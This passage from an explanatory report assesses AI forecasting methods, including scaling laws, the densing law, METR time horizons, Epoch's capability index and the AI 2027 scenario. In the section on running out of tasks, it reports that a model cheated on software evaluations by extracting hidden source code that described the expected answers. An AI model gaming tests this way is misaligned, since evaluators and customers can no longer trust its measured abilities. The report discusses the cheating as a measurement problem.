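*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) replaces the fixed equation with a neural network that learned from public models how accuracy develops during training. The network predicts a model's later scores from its scores so far and its losses on individual tokens. On 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for logistic curves, and it also worked for model families it had not seen. Because it needs earlier scores, it is more useful for checking a run in progress than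 for predicting the performance of a model before training starts.

### Reinforcement learning and inference compute

All of these laws mainly describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can improve a pretrained model with further training, including reinforcement learning, and *Prescriptive Scaling* notes that this can substantially change its scores without changing pretraining compute. The effect varies greatly. OpenAI found that training GPT-4 on human feedback, which mainly taught it to respond as people wanted, made no difference on average to its multiple-choice exam results. But reinforcement learning that rewards correct solutions to mathematical or programming problems directly trains the ability that a benchmark measures, so a law fitted to pretraining alone may greatly underestimate the model's scores.

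Inference compute adds another input. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 5%, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 40% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. The model is the same, but a hundred attempts use about a hundred times as much computing as one. The extra attempts only help if the user can recognise the correct answer, for example by running a program to see whether it works. Real attempts also tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the gain is usually smaller than these figures suggest.

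*Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) models a score as a joint function of training compute and the amount of relevant text the model receives with the question. More text helps until the benefit levels off or the text reaches the model's length limit. The relation held over three orders of magnitude in training compute and four in text length, but the paper tested it only on variants of Llama-2, a model family from 2023.

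The same design would suit reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A tester would start from one pretrained model, fit a curve to its scores at small compute budgets, and predict the score at a much larger one. The prediction would have to state the compute used for reinforcement learning and the number of attempts or tokens allowed per answer. Otherwise its author could reach the predicted score by using more compute on each answer.

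### The densing law

Unlike the other laws in this section, the densing law is a time trend. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, define a model's capability density as

density = effective parameters / actual parameters

A model's density is its effective parameter count divided by its actual parameter count. The effective count is the number of parameters a reference model, trained on one trillion tokens, would need to get the same benchmark score. For example, a model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 8 billion has a density of 2. Xiao and colleagues calculated density for 29 open models on five benchmarks and found that the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months, with an R² of 0.93.

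One example given for the law is the 2.4-billion-parameter MiniCPM, which matched Mistral 7B about four months after Mistral's release. That is about 1.5 doublings of capability per parameter, slightly faster than the law predicts, but one favourable pair is weak evidence.

In the form used for Huawei's claim, the law looks like this:

| Entry | Densing law | Testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Highest density among open base models | The same, with the reference models and benchmarks fixed in advance |
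| Rate | Doubling every 3.3 months | The same, with an error range |
| Target | None | By December 2025, a model with 5.6 billion parameters matches the densest 70-billion-parameter model of December 2024 |
| Failure | None given | No such model on the closing date |

The quantity being measured is the weakest part. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the rate depends on the choice of benchmarks and reference models. Every benchmark also has a maximum score, and near that maximum, a tiny improvement in score corresponds to a very large increase in effective parameters.

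Density can also rise without better techniques. According to Besiroglu and colleagues' equation, a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens has the same loss as one with 19 billion trained on one trillion. Its density would be 2.7 times as high, equivalent to nearly five months of progress under the law, although the developer simply used 15 times as much compute as training it on one trillion tokens would take. Scores can also seem to improve with time because models are trained on material resembling the test, and *Prescriptive Scaling* cites evidence of this.

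The rate can't last long either. If density doubled every 3.3 months for five years, a model with about 240,000 parameters could match one that now needs 70 billion. The smallest reference model has 5 million, and Xiao and colleagues note that most of their small reference models did no better than guessing on the benchmarks. They also found that density grew 50% faster after ChatGPT's release than before, so the rate has already changed once in a short record.

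*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tests the densing law on later models. It measures how well 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 recall facts, and separates the effect of size from that of release date. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, the densing law implies that accuracy at a given size should rise by 1.29 percentage points a month, or about 43 points over the period. The observed rise was 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

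This is strong evidence against a general law of capability per parameter, but it doesn't refute the original claim. Xiao and colleagues tracked the densest models on benchmarks that mostly test reasoning and programming, while the later study estimated an average trend for factual recall. The later study also reports that density on reasoning benchmarks increased between 2024 and 2026. A phone maker could therefore reasonably expect small models to reason better each year, but shouldn't expect them to store many more facts.

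### Putting a date on a performance claim

Suppose a forecaster claims that the reducible loss of the largest training run will halve from its mid-2026 level. If compute grows by a factor of g each year, this takes

T = ln 2 / (γ × ln g)

years. Besiroglu and colleagues give standard errors of 0.02 for both α and β. If those errors are independent, the 95% range for γ is about 0.164 to 0.192. The table combines it with the three growth rates for training compute from the previous section.

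| γ | Compute needed | Threefold a year | Fourfold a year | Fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.164 | 68-fold | 3.8 years | 3.0 years | 2.6 years |
| 0.178 | 49-fold | 3.5 years | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| 0.192 | 37-fold | 3.3 years | 2.6 years | 2.2 years |

The date could fall between autumn 2028 and spring 2030. Uncertainty about compute growth moves the date by 1.1 years if γ is 0.178, while uncertainty about γ moves it by less than half a year if compute growth is fourfold.

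That comparison assumes the equation has the right form and the errors in its constants are as small as estimated. Mlodozeniec and Frei's results suggest much more caution. If compute grows fourfold a year, their factors of 14 to 146 in compute correspond to 1.9 to 3.6 years. These factors apply to 300-fold extrapolations, or about four years of growth, so in the worst case the uncertainty in the date is almost as long as the forecast. A company with many well-tuned runs close to the target scale can make considerably more accurate forecasts.

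Predicting a benchmark score adds another error. If a score is rising by 5 percentage points a year, the average error of 3.56 points for logistic curves equals more than eight months of progress, and the learned predictor's error of 1.99 points equals nearly five months.

A forecast of performance for a given date can also be wrong because methods improve, even when the compute forecast is right. In 2021, competitive forecasters predicted the best MMLU score for the next two years. The 73 forecasters' average predictions were 57.1% for June 2022 and 63.4% for June 2023, but Chinchilla reached 67.6% by March 2022. It scored 7.6 points higher than Gopher with about the same training compute, so a perfect compute forecast would not have predicted the improvement.

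## Dated forecasts from AI task length and capability indices

Forecasters can also extrapolate measured performance over time, without using training compute. The best-known forecast of this kind has so far been too low. Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of software tasks that AI models could complete doubled about every seven months. At that rate, the best model in February 2026 would have completed tasks about 3 hours long, but its measured task length was about 12 hours. Epoch AI's broader index of capability has stayed close to its trend. But measurements of task length became unreliable during 2026, and models manage much shorter tasks in real research work.

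### How METR measures task length

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, evaluates AI models. Its chart of AI progress is so widely followed that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares it with Moore's Law. The chart shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, though the model usually works several times faster.

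Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest asks which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds). A much longer one is to speed up a program for testing financial trades (8 hours).
2. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and averaged the successful attempts. For 21 tasks they estimated the time themselves.
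3. They ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted a logistic curve to its successes and failures.
4. They plotted the 50% point of each curve against the model's release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms.

The curve in step 3 gives the probability of success on a task that takes a person time t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five corresponds to a β of 0.86. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 2.4 hours and 20% of the time on tasks of 60 hours. If the curve held at the extremes, the model's 99% horizon would be about three and a half minutes. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more short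 tasks.

The choice of success rate can therefore move a forecast date considerably. A factor of five is 2.3 doublings, so if horizons double every seven months, models reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about 16 months after they reach 50%.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length may succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Those lengths were close to GPT-5's horizon at the time.

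### Scoring the seven-month trend

Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons had doubled every 207 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Extrapolating this trend, they expected AI to reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031. It is too early to score that forecast, but the doubling rate it relies on can already be compared with later results.

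Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, had a horizon of about 60 minutes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, 346 days later. At the 207-day rate, horizons should have doubled 1.67 times, to 3.2 hours. METR measured about 12 hours, an error of +1.9 doublings. METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, between publishing these two figures, but the correction had a small effect compared with the forecast error.

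*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon, which corresponds to an error between +0.7 and +4.4. The error also depends on the starting model. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, already above the trend line, and starting from it gives a forecast of 4.9 hours and an error of +1.3.

This was hard to foresee from the published doubling-time interval of 166 to 240 days, which covers uncertainty about the past slope but not a change in the slope. Extrapolating from Claude 3.7 Sonnet at the fast end of the interval, a doubling every 166 days, gives a task length of only 4.2 hours.

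### Faster rates and what tests them

Signs of faster growth had already appeared in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling every 143 days from 2024 models alone. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated 135 days for that year up to August. In January 2026 METR (2026) released a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1, and found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. Combining old and new measurements back to 2019 gave 196 days. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the new figures, put the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but predicted that the pace would slow in 2026 or 2027.

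All of these estimates predate Opus 4.6, so its result can test them. Each forecast in the table starts from a leading model available when the estimate was made, and all starting values are rounded.

| Doubling time | Estimated in | Starting point | Forecast for Opus 4.6 | Error in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 207 days | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 3.2 hours | +1.9 |
| 143 days | 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1 hour | 5.4 hours | +1.2 |
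| 135 days | August 2025 | GPT-5, 3 hours | 7.6 hours | +0.7 |
| 131 days | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours | 7.4 hours | +0.7 |
| 89 days | January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, 5 hours | 8.8 hours | +0.4 |

The faster rates did better, but the last two rows are a weak test. Opus 4.6 came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, so the two forecasts differ by a quarter of a doubling, while the interval around the measurement spans 3.6 doublings. Opus 4.6 also can't test the doubling time of about four months that people quoted later in 2026, because that estimate came after the model.

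The forecast date for one-month tasks depends heavily on which of these rates is used. Task length would have to double 3.8 times from 12 hours in February 2026 to reach one month, or 167 hours. That would happen in January 2027 at the 89-day rate, June 2027 at the 131-day rate and April 2028 at the 207-day rate. All three dates are earlier than the range Kwa and colleagues gave. The starting value adds almost as much uncertainty. Using the upper or lower end of Opus 4.6's interval moves the June 2027 date to July 2026 or November 2027, respectively.

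Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast that is easier to score because it included probabilities. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. By March she thought this was much too conservative. Claude Mythos Preview had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours that spring, which was already above her lower figure. Checking whether her median was too low requires measurements in a range where METR's original tasks give little information.

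### When the tasks run out

METR warns that measurements above 16 hours with the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks are unreliable. *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* (The Decoder) reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks are that long. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes to locate the model's 50% point. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, which left its upper limit poorly known, and concludes that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

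The human times are also less certain for long tasks. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the others.

Cheating caused a larger problem in June 2026. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated the cheating. The highest figure is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or about a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR considered none of the three figures a reliable measure of the model's ability.

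A dated target therefore has to include a rule for scoring cheating. Counting cheating as failure seems right for a forecast of useful work, because a customer who asks for a working program gains nothing from one that passes the test only by cheating. But that rule can underestimate what a model could do if it tried to solve the task honestly.

In November METR published an update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The new tasks extend the measurable range,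 but because they differ in kind, they also make the results harder to compare with the older series.

### Does the trend apply to real work?

Marcus argues in *The latest AI scaling graph* that human time is the wrong measure of difficulty. Models can fail at things that people do in seconds, so success on long programming tasks doesn't imply success on every shorter task. This is a sound objection to reading a horizon as a general level of ability. It is a weaker objection to using human time to measure difficulty within METR's own tasks, because the models' average success rate fell steadily as human time increased.

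In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects to METR's tasks because they can be scored automatically, rarely limit resources and involve no other agents. He also calls the sample of people METR timed small and biased. For tasks longer than a minute, Kwa and colleagues had 286 successful human attempts, or three or four per task they timed. Most of the testers had attended leading universities.

METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's daily job. Its testers were also new to each problem. In a small experiment on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the models' performance matched the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. Measured against someone who knows the code well, the horizon could therefore be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings shorter.

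METR's main reply is that such differences affect the level of the trend more than its slope. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as a changing environment, and found that models did worse on messier tasks but improved on them at a similar rate. METR later found similar exponential trends in other subjects, though the time horizons differed widely between subjects. If the measured horizon is ten times too long but the slope is right, every forecast date becomes later by 3.3 doublings, which is 23 months with a 207-day doubling time and 10 months with an 89-day one.

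Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the slope is wrong too. Using data from inside AI companies, he estimated 80% horizons on real research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart and Epoch's index were 33 and 41 times as long, a gap of at least five doublings. He also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the charts implied.

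OpenAI's *Research acceleration* contains figures that help explain the disagreement. From March to October, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's type of curve to each month's two figures, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as typical lengths, gives rough horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
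|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew at a rate between METR's older and newer estimates, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. Agents improved greatly on long tasks but stayed unreliable on short ones, so the curve became flatter. Each curve has only two points, and the 80% values are extrapolated to much shorter tasks, although the October value happens to match Naam's. Researchers may also have given better agents harder work. Even so, METR's 2025 finding that 50% and 80% horizons grow at the same rate may not apply to real research, so a firm that needs dependable results shouldn't plan around a 50% trend.

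An agent's success also depends on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index avoids human task times. It combines results from many benchmarks in a statistical model similar to those used for school exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

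C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch estimates all three together from the available scores. A model can therefore have an index value even if it lacks scores on some benchmarks, and new benchmarks can replace those on which every model scores nearly 100%.

The units have no meaning outside the index. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a rise from 150 to 165 doesn't mean a model is 10% better. Adding results also changes the estimates for older models. The estimate for o1, released in 2024, is 142.3 in one edition of the index and 142.7 in a later one. A forecast should name the edition, or recalculate the starting and final values together.

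Epoch found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since spring 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 154.7 in December 2025. Adding 15 points a year gives a forecast of 165.6 for early September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 167. The forecast was 1.4 points too low, or about five weeks late. At the older rate of roughly 8 points a year, the forecast would have been 160.5, or 6.5 points too low. The newer rate was therefore more accurate, although nine months is a short test and the starting model was chosen afterwards.

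The index doesn't measure doublings directly, but Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. Fifteen points a year would then be three doublings, or one every four months. This agrees with recent estimates from METR's data, but the rule came from comparing the same models on both measures. The agreement is also weak evidence about real work, since both measures use benchmarks.

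Anthropic's models may have improved faster than this. METR studied the company for 11 weeks and found that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Naam notes that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano instead found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appeared to explain much of it.

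The change could also be partly a single jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, matched the data well. A forecaster who treats a one-time jump as part of the trend will predict too much growth, as with Huawei's second layer. Outsiders can't determine whether there was such a jump, because the fastest growth depends on unreleased models and Anthropic redacted important evidence.

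The public record shows less acceleration. From GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-6 Astra, the best score rose about 17 points a year. That record is the right basis for forecasting which public models will be available, but forecasts of what companies have in their laboratories have to allow for faster growth.

### AI 2027 and faster-than-exponential curves

Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It extends METR's trend until AI can do the work of the best programmers, then assumes that AI speeds up AI research. Later advances therefore come faster, and the scenario reaches superhuman AI by the end of 2027.

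The scenario also assumes that the doubling time keeps shrinking, which makes horizons grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes d days and each one takes a fraction s less time than the last, n doublings take

T = d × (1 − (1 − s)^n) / s

T never exceeds d/s, however large n becomes, so the horizon becomes infinite on a definite date. The table starts from a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026, with a first doubling that takes 131 days. It compares a constant doubling time with one that shrinks by 10% after each doubling.

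| Horizon | Constant doubling time | Shrinking doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | June 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | September 2028 | January 2028 |
| Any length | never | September 2029 |

Whether the doubling time is constant or shrinking makes little difference to forecasts for month-long tasks, but a large difference to the most dramatic predictions. Supporters of a shrinking doubling time argue that someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. An AI that could do everything people can do, whatever the length, would also have an infinite time horizon, which an exponential curve never reaches. These are reasonable arguments that the curve must eventually bend upwards, but they can't be used to predict when.

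METR found in March 2025 that an exponential fitted the data much better than a hyperbola, a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. Growth has since sped up, which favours the view that it is faster than exponential. But a single acceleration in 2024 would also explain this, and the two explanations give different forecasts only if the doubling time keeps shrinking.

AI 2027's early forecasts were too fast. One commenter in tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the scenario's curve as predicting an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025. At the time of the comment, GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that AI 2027 had forecast a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, by the end of August. The best score had risen from about 64% to 75%, roughly half the forecast gain.

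In early 2026 the scenario's authors graded its predictions for 2025 and estimated that quantitative progress had been about 65% as fast as forecast. At that pace, the progress forecast for the 32 months from April 2025 to December 2027 would take 49 months, until May 2029.

But AI reached the curve's 4-hour level only a few months late, going by Naam's figure of 4 hours for the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview. The gap has probably widened since. By late 2026 the original curve had reached tasks that take people months, while Naam's comparison implies METR-style estimates of around 9 hours. If "months" means at least 167 hours, the forecast was too high by at least 4.2 doublings.

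But people who follow the scenario disagree about whether it is running late. In November 2026 Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that the twofold acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of AI 2027. Both were judging the speed of AI research, while Naam was judging task length, and progress can be ahead of the scenario on one measure but behind it on the other.

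The scenario's conclusion depends more on the speed of research, but the evidence for that speed is much harder to check. A fair record would treat the original 2027 dates, the later estimates and Kokotajlo's return to 2027 as separate forecasts.

### How expert panels did

Panels of forecasters have also underestimated AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for subject experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. It asked them about three AI benchmarks and about when an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

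| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 44% | 20% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |

For the Olympiad, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the experts and 0.95 for the superforecasters, compared with 0.25 for a forecast of 50%. Four related outcomes are little evidence about forecasting skill in general, because forecasters who missed a single surprise in AI progress could have given all four low probabilities. But the superforecasters did worse than the experts on every question, so a good record in other subjects did not ensure accuracy here.

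The panels and METR's first trend underestimated the pace of AI progress, while AI 2027 mostly overestimated it. A planner therefore can't correct every AI forecast by moving its date earlier.

### The claims in testable form

The table applies the form from the Huawei section to the three main forecasts.

| Entry | Month-long tasks | Epoch's index | AI 2027's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 50% horizon on METR's software tasks | Highest score of a public model | 80% horizon on METR-style software tasks |
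| Starting value | 1 hour in February 2025 | 154.7 in December 2025 | METR's measurements up to early 2025 |
| Rate | Doubling every 207 days | 15 points a year | Doubling time that keeps shrinking |
| Target | 167 hours between mid-2028 and mid-2031 | None; the rate implies about 170 by December 2026 | More than a year by the end of 2027 |
| Settling source | METR, with cheating counted as failure | Epoch AI, with both values from one edition | METR, with the same rule on cheating |
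| Failure | 167 hours reached before mid-2028 or not by mid-2031 | More than 4 points above or below the forecast after a year | A horizon below 2,000 hours at the end of 2027 |
| Record so far | +1.9 doublings after one year | +1.4 points after nine months | A few months late at 4 hours, further behind since |

The 4-point margin for Epoch's index is a judgement. It is just over half the yearly gap between the newer and older rates, so it would reject the older rate after one year.

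The settling source is the hardest entry to fill in for month-long tasks. If a model's true success rate is 50%, measuring it on only 5 tasks near the target length gives a standard error of 22 percentage points, while 50 tasks would reduce that to 7. But three successful human attempts at each of 50 month-long tasks would take about 25,000 hours, ten times the human work in Kwa and colleagues' entire study. METR could instead ask experts to estimate the times, as it has for most of its long tasks, but the date would then depend partly on how well they judge the length of projects nobody has done.
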